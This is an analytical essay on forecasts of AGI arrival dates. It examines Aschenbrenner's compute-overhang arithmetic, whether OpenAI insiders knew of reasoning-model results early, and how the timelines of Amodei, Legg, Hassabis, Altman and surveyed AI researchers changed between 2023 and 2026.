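To estimate what the overhang was worth, Aschenbrenner turned to Jones's experiments with the board game Hex. He read them as showing that about 1.2 OOMs of extra test-time compute can replace 1 OOM of training compute. The conversion is then

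training OOMs replaced ≈ test-time OOMs / 1.2

and going from hundreds of tokens to millions gives 4 / 1.2 ≈ 3.3. He rounded this down to 3 in the essay, roughly the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and up to 3.5 when he spoke to Patel. Jones's own figure, a factor of about 15 in test-time compute for every factor of 10 in training, gives 3.4.

Aschenbrenner rightly introduced this calculation with an "if". Unlike a Hex program, a language model that makes a mistake early in a long chain of thought may build everything after it on that mistake. If language models needed 2 OOMs of thinking to replace 1 of training, the full overhang would be worth only 2 OOMs of training. If developers could extend useful thinking only to tens of thousands of tokens, the Hex ratio would give 2 / 1.2 ≈ 1.7 OOMs.

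### Are these OOMs all the same thing?

Anyone with the records can measure an OOM of training compute by counting operations, but unhobbling has no such unit. The hundredfold gain from human feedback is based on which answers people prefer, the tenfold gain from chain of thought on scores on reasoning problems, and the Hex ratio on strength at a board game, so their sum would have no clear meaning. Aschenbrenner admitted that these gains were hard to put on the same scale as compute and left them out of his total of 5 OOMs.

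The step from 5 OOMs to AGI is also weakly supported. It rests on one earlier jump of similar size and on a comparison with children, who differ greatly from language models. Two months after the essays appeared, Kannegieter (2024) objected in *AI Timelines and National Security* that Aschenbrenner's case for imminent AGI depends on assumptions that need more scrutiny. This seems especially true of the comparison with children. GPT-4 could beat most high-school students on standard exams while failing at jobs that a teenager could learn in a week, so a model with a doctoral student's exam scores might fail at a doctoral student's job.

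Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* instead compares models with the spread of human scores on exams and contests. It estimates, with large uncertainty, that each OOM of effective compute is worth about one standard deviation. The estimate comes partly from GPT-4, which scored about one standard deviation above GPT-3.5 with perhaps 1 to 1.5 OOMs more effective compute. On those figures, another 5 OOMs would put a model between 3.3 and 5 standard deviations above GPT-4. Even such a huge improvement in exam performance wouldn't show whether the model could run a project for a month.

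The same measure gives a rough estimate of the value of reasoning. Redwood Research finds that o1 was about one standard deviation better than o1-preview in mathematics and programming contests, and that OpenAI's next reasoning model, o3, improved on o1 by about the same amount. Those two steps were therefore worth around 2 OOMs of ordinary progress on these tests. Aschenbrenner's estimate of 3 OOMs for the whole overhang looks reasonable by comparison, although reasoning training helps most in contests like these, which have checkable answers.

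### Taking long thinking out of the forecast

If nobody had found a way to make models think for longer by the end of 2027, Aschenbrenner's forecast would have lost the 3 OOMs from the Hex conversion but kept the 5 OOMs from training compute and algorithms. He thought those 5 OOMs were enough for another jump as big as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and he told Patel that scaling alone would deliver it by 2027 or 2028. In the essay, he wrote that a breakthrough on the overhang could bring AGI "even earlier" than 2027. If he had written nothing else, his date would not depend on long thinking.

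If AGI had needed all 8 OOMs, losing 3 of them would delay it by about three years at Aschenbrenner's rate of 1 OOM a year, to around 2030 or 2031.

Aschenbrenner forecast a "drop-in remote worker", an AI that could join a company, learn how it operates, and independently complete a big project over several weeks. A model that loses its way after a few hundred tokens can't do this, however good those tokens are. He made a similar point himself, writing that a scientist who could think about a problem for only five minutes would make no breakthroughs. He also warned that if unhobbling fell short, the result would be "expert chatbots, rather than expert coworkers". Since he defined AGI as the coworker, his forecast would not include AGI without long thinking, even with all 5 OOMs.

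Scaling might partly make up for this. Aschenbrenner mentioned a second route to agents in the interview, in which bigger models become so reliable at each step that they can get through long tasks anyway. If a task has n steps, each step succeeds with probability r, and a single failure ruins the whole, then

P(success) = rⁿ

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes 37% of its 100-step tasks, and one that gets each step right 99.9% of the time finishes 90%. Aschenbrenner called making each step more reliable the brute-force way, and thought teaching models to stop and think would be quicker. The chance he gave AGI by 2027 without long thinking was therefore low but probably not zero.

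Aschenbrenner also looked to reinforcement learning as one way past the "data wall", the danger that developers would run out of text for pretraining. Meta had trained Llama 3 on over 15 trillion tokens, while a cleaned-up copy of much of the public internet came to about 30 trillion. Developers can reuse text, but academic work suggested that this stops helping after about 16 passes. He wrote that without new methods, progress would level off despite enormous investment. The other remedies he listed were synthetic data (text that models write for training) and self-play. If reinforcement learning on language models had failed completely, his forecast would have lost long thinking and possibly some of the 5 OOMs.

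Aschenbrenner's forecast needed long thinking to work by 2027, but not by June 2024. Six months to three years from the interview means December 2024 to June 2027, all before his deadline. He had allowed for the discovery in advance, much as Kokotajlo had in 2021. He gave no probability of success, but he described getting past the data wall as his base case. Secret news of a working method would have made him more confident in 2027 but given him little reason to change the year.

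### What he may have known

Aschenbrenner wrote in a notice at the front of the essays that, although he used to work at OpenAI, everything in them came from public information, his own ideas, general knowledge of the field or "SF-gossip", meaning talk in San Francisco. Gossip could include company secrets, even though the notice seems to rule them out. In his chapter on security, he complained that thousands of people across the AI companies had access to the most important secrets and that they chatted at parties. If a researcher at such a party mentioned that reinforcement learning was working on chains of thought, the remark would count as gossip but would also give listeners advance knowledge of reasoning models.

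An attentive outsider could have written the technical content of the overhang passage without a leak, though few outsiders were paying that much attention. Jones had published the Hex results in 2021. When Aschenbrenner complained that models mostly didn't think before answering, he added in a footnote that people were working on it and linked to Quiet-STaR, a public paper from March 2024 on training language models to do this. He linked to a public post by Brown for the rise in GPT-4's score on a set of contest mathematics problems, from about 50% at its release to 72%. Schulman had also discussed similar ideas on Patel's podcast in May.

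He also reported a rumour that all the leading companies were making "massive research bets" on ways past the data wall, including reinforcement learning, so he knew roughly where they were looking. He quoted Amodei's remark on Patel's podcast that a data shortage would probably not stop progress because there were many ways around it. He noted that any research results were proprietary. None of this shows whether he had heard that one company's approach had worked.

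Aschenbrenner was certainly close to people who knew about the results. He dedicated the essays to Sutskever, and thanked him and Leike, among others, for "formative discussions". Sutskever had contributed to o1, but he also co-led Aschenbrenner's team, so they had plenty of other things to discuss. The acknowledgement shows that Aschenbrenner could have learned about the results from him, but falls far short of showing that he did.

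Some of the wording is very close to what OpenAI later described. Aschenbrenner imagined that a little reinforcement learning might teach a model to write, for example, that something didn't look right and that it should double-check. Lightman's team had watched its model do almost exactly this. But the resemblance is weak evidence, because anyone imagining a model correcting itself would write the same thing.

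Aschenbrenner's predicted timing is slight evidence against foreknowledge. He told Patel that nobody would solve the problem within the next month and that six months was the earliest date. OpenAI released o1-preview three months later. In the chapter on security, he placed the key algorithmic breakthroughs for AGI in the next 12 to 24 months. Someone who had seen the autumn 2023 results might have given a shorter minimum. But by "unlocking" the overhang he meant months of independent work, which o1-preview could not do, so he may have known about the early results and still given this range honestly.

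He also had good reasons to be vague. OpenAI had just dismissed him over an alleged leak, and a former employee who reveals a trade secret can expect a lawsuit. He had turned down an exit agreement, giving up equity worth close to a million dollars, so that he could speak freely. But refusing to sign doesn't usually end a former employee's duty to protect the company's research. Whether or not he knew about Strawberry, he would probably have written much the same thing, describing a promising possibility and citing public references. The text therefore can't settle whether he knew. A test score or scaling curve from an unreleased model could have settled it, but the overhang passage has neither.

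#### An earlier date for the same forecast

The interview contains better evidence on where the 2027 date came from. According to Aschenbrenner, OpenAI's main example of confidential material in the document he had shared was a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. He said he wrote the document a couple of months after the company announced the Superalignment team. The announcement came on 5 July 2023, so the document dates from about September, shortly before Brown became convinced that reasoning worked.

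Aschenbrenner told this story in his own defence and gave the date from memory, although OpenAI has the document and could contradict him. A bigger problem is that he may have been planning for 2027 while privately expecting AGI later. The Superalignment team had publicly given itself until July 2027, and he said that the line reflected this horizon. Even so, the year was already in his work before the strongest early results, so he probably did not get it from them.

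Near the end of the essays, he wrote that AGI no longer felt abstract to him and that he could "see how AGI will be built". He claimed to know roughly which algorithms developers would combine and which problems they still had to solve. He used similar words with Patel and placed the change in 2023, the year he worked at OpenAI and the public discovered ChatGPT and GPT-4. The shock of those models, his first months inside an AI company and news of the reasoning work could all have contributed. He didn't separate them, so these remarks don't show that he had seen a secret result.

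He spoke about the essays again on 30 September 2024, eighteen days after o1-preview's release. The abstract for the talk, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Situational Awareness* (2024), still gives AGI by 2027. By his own argument, an early breakthrough on the overhang could have justified an earlier date. But the abstract repeats the June summary word for word, so the date may be unchanged only because the text was reused.

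### How the essays have held up

Readers have since treated the overhang passage as one of Aschenbrenner's best predictions. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026), which checks his forecasts against evidence up to May 2026, finds that most of his technology and infrastructure forecasts had come true or were on course, while most of his political ones had not. It credits him with predicting "a model category that did not yet exist".

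That is too generous, because OpenAI had been developing this kind of model for months, and Aschenbrenner had worked there for part of that time. The review also says o1 arrived four months after the essays, but o1-preview came out after three months and the full version after six. It traces his reasoning to research on AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. In the essays, he used AlphaGo to illustrate how a model can improve beyond human examples through self-play. He cited Jones's work on Hex for the trade-off between thinking and training, though he may have caused the confusion by calling it a paper on AlphaGo in the interview.

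The review responds to the objection that people in San Francisco simply had better information by saying that test-time compute "was not yet inside-the-lab consensus" in June 2024, but it gives no source. Brown's account supports this in part, since colleagues at OpenAI did argue over how much the early results mattered. But an idea can be well known to the people working on it without being consensus, and Altman had already singled out reasoning in his interview with Gates. Aschenbrenner deserves credit for explaining in public, with numbers, why longer thinking would matter, but it is much less clear that he saw this before the companies did.

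He also expected models to master GPQA, a test of PhD-level science questions, within a generation or two. When he wrote, Anthropic's best model, Claude 3 Opus, scored about 60% by majority vote over 32 attempts, and experts in the relevant field scored about 80%. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* counts this forecast as a success, citing a score of 94.3% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The first big step came much sooner, in September 2024, when OpenAI's o1 scored 77.3% with a single attempt per question. OpenAI achieved this through reinforcement learning and longer thinking, so the result supports his argument about unhobbling more than his count of training OOMs.

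Forethought noted in 2025 that attempts to scale up pretraining had run into difficulties since GPT-4, that no models much larger than GPT-4 had appeared, and that companies had shifted towards spending more compute when a model answers. If so, the 5 OOMs Aschenbrenner's forecast relied on came more slowly than he expected after the essays, and the overhang he had left out of the total contributed more to AI progress. Someone who had relied only on the compute trendlines would have had reason in 2025 to push back their AGI date, while someone who had also counted on longer thinking could have kept the same date.

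One shorter-term forecast differs between copies of the essays. On his website, Aschenbrenner writes that by 2025 or 2026 machines will outpace "many college graduates". A PDF copy dated 6 June 2024 lacks the word "many", which makes the prediction harder to fulfil. His forecast for AGI itself runs to the end of 2027, so it can't be judged yet. He has also bet money on it through an investment firm focused on AGI.

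## Forecasts by people without OpenAI's results

Aschenbrenner was so close to OpenAI's reasoning work that nobody can tell how much he had heard about it. People at competing companies had far less access to that work, and most academic researchers had none. If these outsiders expected AGI as soon as OpenAI's staff did, short timelines didn't require knowing OpenAI's results. If their forecasts also changed at the same times and by similar amounts, something other than the results probably changed the OpenAI staff's forecasts too.

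### How far behind the competitors were

Ryan Greenblatt, a colleague of Shlegeris at Redwood Research, has written that OpenAI misjudged its competitors when it released o1. A source he considers credible told him that OpenAI employees thought other leading companies had already worked out something similar. According to the source, those companies were substantially behind, and the release helped them much more than OpenAI expected.

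This is hearsay and deserves about as much weight as an anonymous press report. Shlegeris heard a similar story, but he and Greenblatt work together and may have heard it from the same person. Noam Brown's story of a competitor alarmed by the release is also second-hand, but it is better evidence because he worked on o1 and speaks under his own name.

Release dates are also consistent with this. Google released its first experimental reasoning model in December 2024, three months after o1-preview, and Anthropic released its first in February 2025, five months after. Three months is short, though, so Google had probably begun some of the work before o1-preview came out.

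OpenAI's competitors may have had the idea for reasoning models before they saw OpenAI's results. By 2022, rewarding a language model for correct answers to problems that a computer can check was a fairly obvious thing to try, and any large company could have tried it on a small scale. But they didn't know how well it would work with much more compute until OpenAI released its model. The release also let them study how the model behaved.

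The comparison is weaker if leaks had told competitors about some of OpenAI's results. The press first reported on Q* in November 2023, at least one person who knew about Strawberry took a job at a competitor before the release, and Jan Leike moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in May 2024. In Patel's *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, an interview from 8 August 2023, Amodei said that a company of 1,000 people who all know every secret is guaranteed to have a leaker and a spy, so Anthropic had begun to share training improvements only with the people who needed them. But two of the competitors' clearest forecasts date from August and October 2023, before the press reports on Q*.

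### Amodei's forecasts at Anthropic

Amodei made the earlier of those two forecasts in the same interview, when Patel asked when AI would be "kind of human level". He said that in two or three years a model might seem like a generally well-educated person, even to someone who talked to it for an hour. Two to three years from the interview was August 2025 to August 2026.

People sometimes quote this as a forecast of AGI, but Amodei distinguished it from three other thresholds: AI that does most AI research, AI that seriously changes the economy, and AI that threatens human existence. He thought these might come later, but was unsure of the timing. To speed up AI research, for example, a model has to help the thousand best experts, so being better than an average person at everything may not be enough. Businesses also need time to fit a new tool into their work.

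He gave no probability for the forecast, but later in the interview he discussed his warning that models might help people carry out large biological attacks within two or three years, and said the chance "could be 50-50". If he meant similar odds when he gave the same time frame earlier, his forecast was closer to a median than to a firm prediction.

His main reason was scaling. He expected spending on the largest models to rise about 100-fold while chips and algorithms also improved. He thought the most likely obstacle was a deliberate slowdown for safety, and he considered it very unlikely that the scaling laws would simply stop holding.

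Reinforcement learning had a smaller part in Amodei's argument. He said models were poor at correcting their errors and at extended tasks, and that progress on long tasks would depend on reinforcement learning. He didn't expect this training to take much extra compute, because he thought people had underestimated how much models learn in pretraining. Kokotajlo and Aschenbrenner made much the same argument.

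After GPT-3 appeared in 2020, Amodei wondered whether developers should spend as much effort on reinforcement learning as on pretraining, but scaling then kept working better than he had expected. He told Patel that if bigger models stopped improving, he would turn to some form of reinforcement learning. He thought progress would then be slower, because someone would have to design the goal that the model trains toward. OpenAI's result would have made this fallback look much better, but his forecast didn't rely on it.

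#### The interview with Ezra Klein

Amodei spoke at length again in April 2024, five months after the Q* reports, on Ezra Klein's New York Times podcast. In *KleinAmpdei Transcript Truncated*, a blog's copy of the transcript, he rejects AGI as a target. He compared it to Chicago, saying that a traveller talks about going to Chicago from far away but has to think about which street to take after arriving. He expected models to improve smoothly, with no single point that mattered most.

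He did give dates for Anthropic's safety levels, a scale of how dangerous a model is. He thought level 3, at which a model substantially raises the risk of biological or cyber attacks, could easily come that year or the next, and that level 4 could come between 2025 and 2028. A level 4 model might give a country like North Korea a substantial military advantage, or come close to copying itself and surviving without human help.

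Level 4 differs too much from the well-educated conversation partner of August 2023 for the gap between their dates to show how much his forecast changed. The new range still begins in 2025 and ends two years later than the old one, so the dates give no sign that news of Q* had made him expect faster progress.

Amodei also gave a timeline for AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user. A junior programmer's task might involve 20 or 30 steps in a row, so each step has to be very reliable, as Aschenbrenner also argued. Amodei thought reaching that reliability would take one to four more generations of models, with a new generation every four to eight months. He put the total at 3 to 24 months, although his figures multiply out to between 4 and 32 months.

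Amodei said agents mainly needed "a little bit more scale". He thought reinforcement learning was probably good enough as a basic technique, but that figuring out how to use it would "probably take some time". One would expect this from the head of a company that had the idea but not OpenAI's result, so it slightly supports Greenblatt's story. But Amodei had good reason not to reveal such a result if Anthropic had one.

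Klein suggested that AI might become superhuman at coding because code either runs or doesn't, which gives quick feedback. Amodei agreed that coding agents would advance substantially faster than agents that depend on human opinions. OpenAI was then using this kind of automatic check to train its reasoning models, but Klein, a journalist with no access to that work, had thought of the advantage himself.

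Amodei said his only evidence for continued exponential progress was that such predictions seemed to have been right for the last few years. He expected them to stay right but admitted he might be wrong. He called the case for imminent danger "a line on a graph that weirdos like me believe in". *Dario Amodei on "AGI" and the exponential curve* (2024), a blog post from the day after the interview, quotes several of the same passages but disagrees with him about how long the same public trend would last. It predicts that scaling will stop working at some point in the next decade or two.

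ChatGPT doesn't seem to have shortened Amodei's forecast either. He told Klein that in 2021 and 2022 he was puzzled that the public paid so little attention as models kept improving, and wondered whether he had been wrong about their economic value. The excitement he had expected for years then came with ChatGPT. He was describing himself as having been right early, which calls for some caution. But he had led the development of GPT-3, so he had less to learn from ChatGPT than the public did.

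Patel considers Amodei's 2023 forecast basically accurate, according to *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*. Amodei told Patel in 2026 that progress had matched his expectations to within a year or two, though he might not have predicted how much of it would be in code. Someone at a competing company could therefore name about the right date more than a year before o1-preview. The forecast's accuracy doesn't show that scaling alone was enough, because developers had added reasoning training by 2026.

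### Legg and Hassabis at Google DeepMind

Shane Legg repeated his old date for AGI just as Brown was becoming convinced at OpenAI, giving a 50% chance of AGI by 2028 in Patel's *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, an interview from 26 October 2023. He defined AGI as a machine that can do the sorts of cognitive things people can typically do. To test for it, he would give the machine a very broad set of tasks, then ask people to look for an ordinary task it still failed.

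Legg said he formed this view around 2001, after reading Ray Kurzweil's book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He concluded that computing power and data would grow exponentially for decades, which would give people a strong incentive to invent algorithms that could use them. He expected that during the 2020s it would become possible to train a model on far more data than a person experiences in a lifetime, and that this would eventually lead to AGI. By 2023 he thought that first step had happened.

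Legg also thought language models lacked something very close to what OpenAI was building. He said a model that answers straight away is "blurting out the first thing" and needs what psychologists call System 2, or slow, deliberate thought. It should list its options, work out what would follow from each and reason step by step. Legg raised this while explaining how to make AI behave ethically, but he also said real creativity requires a search through many possibilities. His example was a famous move that AlphaGo had rated unlikely but then found through search to be very good.

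None of this made Legg push his date back. He saw no "big blockers" and thought a number of years of research would probably solve the remaining problems. He based this partly on AIXI, a theoretical design for general intelligence that combines an ideal predictor with search and a reward signal. Language models are very good predictors, so he thought much of the work was already done. Legg already gave longer thinking a high chance of success, so by the earlier arithmetic, news that it worked would have moved his forecast very little.

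In the later forecast that The Decoder reports, Legg defined "minimal AGI" in nearly the same words he had used for AGI in 2023, so he kept the same target after the public learned about reasoning models.

Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive, was more cautious. In *Demis Hassabis*, from 28 February 2024, Patel mentioned Legg's forecast of 2028 and asked Hassabis for his own. Hassabis declined to give a specific number, but said he wouldn't be surprised by AGI-like systems within the next decade, that is, by early 2034. He added that in 2010 the founders had planned DeepMind as a 20-year project and that it was on track, which points to about 2030.

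Hassabis thought better language models were necessary for AGI but probably not sufficient. DeepMind was working on layering planning methods like those of AlphaZero, its program for Go and chess, on top of a language model. He suggested that such a system might chain lines of reasoning together and search among them. He said roughly half of DeepMind's effort went to scaling and half to inventing new methods.

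Hassabis expected better models to reduce the computation this search needs. Traditional chess programs look at millions of positions before each move, AlphaZero at tens of thousands, and a human grandmaster at a few hundred. With a better model of the game, a program can skip more of the bad moves. The harder problem was how to reward a system outside games, where nobody has defined winning, though he thought scientific problems usually have goals that people can specify.

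The Q* reports were three months old when Hassabis said this, so they may have encouraged him to talk about search. But he had reason to do so without them, because DeepMind's founders had chosen reinforcement learning, search and deep learning as their three main methods long before. The founders may even have favored a different solution from OpenAI's, because Hassabis described a separate planning mechanism, whereas OpenAI trained its model to search within its own chain of thought.

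Talking about reasoning is weak evidence that a forecaster had access to OpenAI's results. In these interviews, Amodei, Legg and Hassabis each said models still needed better reasoning, search or training on long tasks, and each expected developers to achieve it. Leaders of competing companies largely shared the view Altman gave Gates, that reasoning might be the most important area of progress.

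### Academic researchers and public forecasters

Academic researchers had much longer timelines, but theirs moved the most. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. It asked when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2047. A similar survey in the summer of 2022 had given 2060.

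| Survey | Date with a 50% chance | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| Late 2019 | 2060 | 41 |
| Summer 2022 | 2060 | 38 |
| October 2023 | 2047 | 24 |

The 2019 figure comes from *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), a separate survey that used a slightly easier definition, "every or almost every task". The forecast date barely changed for six years, then moved 13 years earlier in about 15 months.

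OpenAI released both ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the last two surveys. The second survey closed on 24 October 2023, four weeks before the press reported Q*, so the reports can't have caused the jump. A few respondents worked at AI companies, including Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who agreed to be named as a participant. But 1,714 people answered this question, so a handful with inside knowledge could not have moved the combined date by 13 years.

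The public shock of ChatGPT and GPT-4 is the natural explanation for the change, though some of it could come from the survey itself. Grace and colleagues recruited from six venues in 2023 instead of two, but where they checked, people from the original two gave very similar answers to everyone else. Only 15% of those contacted took part, though they found no sign that this caused a large bias.

The wording of the question mattered more. Half the respondents estimated how likely the machines were to exist by certain years, and their combined forecast was 34 years. The others named the years for certain probabilities, and their combined forecast was 17 years. Even the longer forecast was shorter than the combined forecast of 37 years in 2022, so wording can't explain the whole shift.

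A 13-year jump also sounds bigger than the change of mind behind it. In 2022, respondents gave a 10% chance by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2060. On a straight line between those points, their chance for 2047 was

10% + (18 / 31) × 40% ≈ 33%

By 2023 the probability had risen by roughly 17 percentage points, to 50%. This moved the middle date 13 years earlier because respondents had spread their probability over many decades. Their forecasts for 32 narrower tasks moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of the 32 moved later.

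The respondents did not expect rapid progress in mathematical reasoning. They thought AI would need 22 years to prove theorems fit for a top mathematics journal, and 27 years to solve a famous open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. In the discussion of *The case for AGI by 2030*, one participant complains that in 2023 researchers didn't expect AI to write simple Python programs until 2025, although it could probably do so already. Such errors make the survey a poor guide to when AGI will arrive, but it can still show when opinion changed.

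These researchers had longer timelines even though they agreed with Amodei and Legg that computing power mattered. They evidently disagreed about how soon there would be enough of it. Grace and colleagues asked them how much slower AI would have progressed over the past decade with only half as much of each input. On average, respondents thought a smaller fall in the price of computing would have slowed progress most, and less researcher effort or algorithmic progress would have slowed it least.

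Metaculus is less useful for dating the change. According to 80,000 Hours, its median forecast for AGI came 37 years closer between 2020 and February 2026. That period includes GPT-3, ChatGPT, GPT-4, the Q* reports and o1, so the two endpoints can't show how much of the shift came before November 2023.

### Comparing the groups

Economists often deal with this kind of problem through a method called difference-in-differences. They measure how much a group changed after some event, then subtract the change in a similar group that the event did not affect. Here the event is OpenAI's result, and the calculation would be

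effect = (OpenAI later − OpenAI earlier) − (others later − others earlier)

If OpenAI's typical forecast date had moved from 2031 to 2027 while everyone else's moved from 2031 to 2030, the difference would be −4 − (−1) = −3, meaning that access to the results had brought OpenAI's forecasts three years closer.

| Group | Before the Q* reports | From the reports to August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Kokotajlo: median of 2027 for AI that can do nearly all remote jobs | Schulman: median of about 2029 for AI that can do his own job |
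| Anthropic | Amodei: a well-educated conversation partner, perhaps by 2025 or 2026 | Amodei: safety level 4, perhaps between 2025 and 2028 |
| Google DeepMind | Legg: 50% chance of AGI by 2028 | Hassabis: no surprise if AGI-like systems come by 2034; a 20-year plan ending in 2030 is on track |
| AI researchers | 50% chance by 2060 in 2022, by 2047 in October 2023 | |

The formula's result for the OpenAI and DeepMind rows depends on which date is used for Hassabis. OpenAI's date moves two years later, from 2027 to 2029. If Hassabis's date is 2034, DeepMind's moves six years later and the effect is 2 − 6 = −4 years, which makes foreknowledge look important. But if his date is 2030, which comes from the same interview answer, DeepMind's also moves two years later and the effect is zero. Each row also compares two different people, so the dates could have moved without anyone at either company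 changing their mind.

The calculation therefore can't rule out that the results shortened timeline forecasts at OpenAI by two or three years. It also assumes that without the results, forecasts at OpenAI and its competitors would have changed by the same amount. A leak to Anthropic or an encouraging experiment of DeepMind's own would break that assumption and make the effect look smaller than it was.

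The levels of the forecasts are more informative than the changes in them. Legg's 50% date, from a company without OpenAI's results, is a year earlier than the one Schulman gave after OpenAI had them, though Schulman's job is harder to automate than typical cognitive work. Patel interviewed both men, so the gap doesn't come from a difference between interviewers. Insiders did not need access to OpenAI's results to have short timelines. The earlier example assumed a 70% chance that an uninformed insider would give a short timeline. The forecasts from competitors' leaders make that figure look reasonable, although three famous executives are not a random sample of their companies' staff.

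Legg's date is 19 years earlier than the researchers' 2047, and Schulman's is 18 years earlier. AI Impacts found a similar gap, two decades, between AGI researchers and other AI researchers in older forecasts, so secret results at OpenAI aren't needed to explain Schulman's.

Incentives are harder to rule out as an explanation for early forecasts, because OpenAI's competitors had them too. In 2023, Anthropic was pitching investors on how decisive the models of 2025 and 2026 would be. Academics had less to gain from an early date and gave the latest ones, but the same pattern would appear if people who expected AI sooner were more likely to join AI companies. Legg is the best counterexample to the incentive explanation, since he had settled on his date before DeepMind existed.

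## How forecasts changed after the release

When OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, the public learned that longer thinking worked, which the company's reasoning team had known for months. Forecasters who had already counted on reasoning models had little reason to change their dates, while those who had doubted the method had more. By the earlier arithmetic, the size of a forecaster's revision depends on p, the probability they had given to longer thinking working, and on the difference between A and B, their probabilities of AGI by a given date with and without it.

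A forecast can change little either because p was already high or because A and B are nearly equal. Kokotajlo's p was already high in 2021, and anyone at OpenAI who had seen the results had a p of almost 100% by September 2024. A and B are nearly equal for a sceptic who believes that AGI needs some other missing ability, so the sceptic would barely change their forecast even if the release were a complete surprise.

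### Altman's dates

Eleven days after the release, Altman (2024) wrote in *The Intelligence Age* that superintelligence was possible "in a few thousand days", though it might take longer. Morris (2024) calculated in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just ‘a few thousand days’* that 2,000 days is 5.5 years and 5,000 days is just under 14. Counted from 23 September 2024, these periods end in March 2030 and June 2038.

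OpenAI's 2023 posts gave timelines at least as short as the "few thousand days" in Altman's new essay, although Lockwood, whose website collects AI predictions by date, lists that phrase as a shortened estimate. The May post's outer limit of 2033 falls about 3,160 days after the essay, and only the shortest reading of "a few thousand days" comes close to the July post's "this decade". By switching from years to days, Altman made the date sound nearer than it was.

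He explained the phrase that November in *How To Build The Future* (2024), an interview for Y Combinator, the start-up investor he once ran. He called it "our hope, our guess, whatever", and imagined the progress of the past three years continuing for another three, six or nine, until late 2027, 2030 or 2033. He put nine years at about 3,500 days, when it is closer to 3,300, so he evidently had not calculated this carefully.

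Altman was more definite about how to build AGI. In the November interview, he said that for the first time he felt "we actually know what to do", although it would still take a huge amount of work. Some commentators think he changed his mind between this interview and a more famous essay in January, but they leave out this statement and quote only a milder remark from the interview about the rate of progress continuing.

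Altman did describe one change of mind. On OpenAI's five-level scale, o1 was a "Reasoner", the second level. He had been telling people that agents, the third level, would follow quickly, but that innovators, the fourth, would need at least medium-sized new ideas. Then a team at a Y Combinator hackathon used o1 to improve an airfoil step by step, from a shape that couldn't fly to one with a competitive amount of lift. This and a few other demonstrations convinced him that people could get a great deal of innovation out of current models by using them creatively. He had probably known about the reasoning work for a year by then, but he still learned more about what it could do from how outsiders used o1.

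Altman also recalled a flip chart from OpenAI's earliest days, around the start of 2016, with the plan to "do a big unsupervised model and then solve RL". OpenAI later built o1 in roughly that order, with pretraining, a form of unsupervised learning, followed by reinforcement learning (RL). If he remembers it correctly, the founders had counted on something like reasoning training from the start. But he also said he had no idea then that language models would be the way to do it, and he told the story after the plan had worked.

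#### Dates for AGI

Going by the dates alone, Altman's forecasts became bolder after the release. In March 2024 he had told Fridman only that he expected "quite capable systems" by the end of the decade. That autumn he began to give dates for AGI itself. Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says AGI would have 'whooshed by'* quotes him imagining that in five years, or by November 2029, people would say "the AGI moment came and went". In January 2025, according to Time, he told Bloomberg that AGI would probably arrive during Donald Trump's term, which ends in January 2029.

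But Altman had also adopted a less demanding definition of AGI. He had told Fridman that AGI implied a major transition in the world, but by December 2024 he thought it would "matter much less" than people expected and that a long period of continued development would separate it from superintelligence. He told Bloomberg that AGI had become "a very sloppy term", and Keegan (2025) reports in *Altman* that he admitted to moving the goalposts. A less demanding definition brings the forecast date forward even without new research results, so we can't tell from these statements how much of the change came from reasoning models.

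In the same month, Altman (2025) wrote in *Reflections* that OpenAI was "now confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". He gave no year for AGI. In the next sentence, he said that the first AI agents may "join the workforce" in 2025. TechRadar's *Sam Altman predicts artificial superintelligence (AGI) will happen this year* (2025) conflated the two statements. Two weeks later, Fortune (2025) reported that Altman was telling followers to lower their expectations, because posts by OpenAI staff had fed rumours that the company already had AGI.

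Altman's confidence clearly rose from September to January, but his date for superintelligence stayed where OpenAI's had been in 2023. His later statements have kept to the same decade. Fortune (2025) reported that in September 2025 he said he would be "very surprised" if by 2030 there were no extraordinarily capable models that could do things people can't. In June 2026, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030*, still gave 2030 as Altman's date and reported that his rivals expected it sooner.

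#### A newer secret

Altman may have grown more confident because of o3, OpenAI's next reasoning model. On 20 December 2024, Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI had unveiled o3 and was letting only safety researchers apply to use it. "Reflections" came out in January, after the announcement, so by then an outsider who had seen o3's scores could have become more confident for the same reason. The November interview, however, came out more than a month before the announcement. OpenAI was very probably working on o3 by then, so Altman's new sense of knowing what to do may have come from results that nobody outside the company had seen.

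The revision test works best if insiders learn nothing new around the time of the release, but people at a company that is always training models usually know of more recent results than the public does. Altman could have learned nothing from the release of o1-preview and still become more confident that autumn because of o3. His confidence in late 2024 is therefore weak evidence of what caused his forecasts in 2023.

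### Amodei and Hassabis

Amodei's best-known forecast came a month after o1-preview, in the essay "Machines of Loving Grace". Fast Company (2024) reported on 21 October that the essay said what Amodei calls powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026. Lockwood quotes part of the definition, which says powerful AI could take on tasks lasting hours, days or weeks and finish them by itself, as a smart employee would, and that its developer could run millions of copies.

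In August 2023 Amodei expected a model that could pass for a generally well-educated person in an hour's conversation by 2025 or 2026. His later forecast was for a far more capable system at nearly the same date. His timeline seems to have shortened, since in 2023 he thought that AI able to do most AI research might come later.

But "as early as" gives only the early end of a range. According to Time, the academic researchers surveyed in October 2023 gave a 10% chance that AI would outperform people by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, so they too could have said "as early as 2027".

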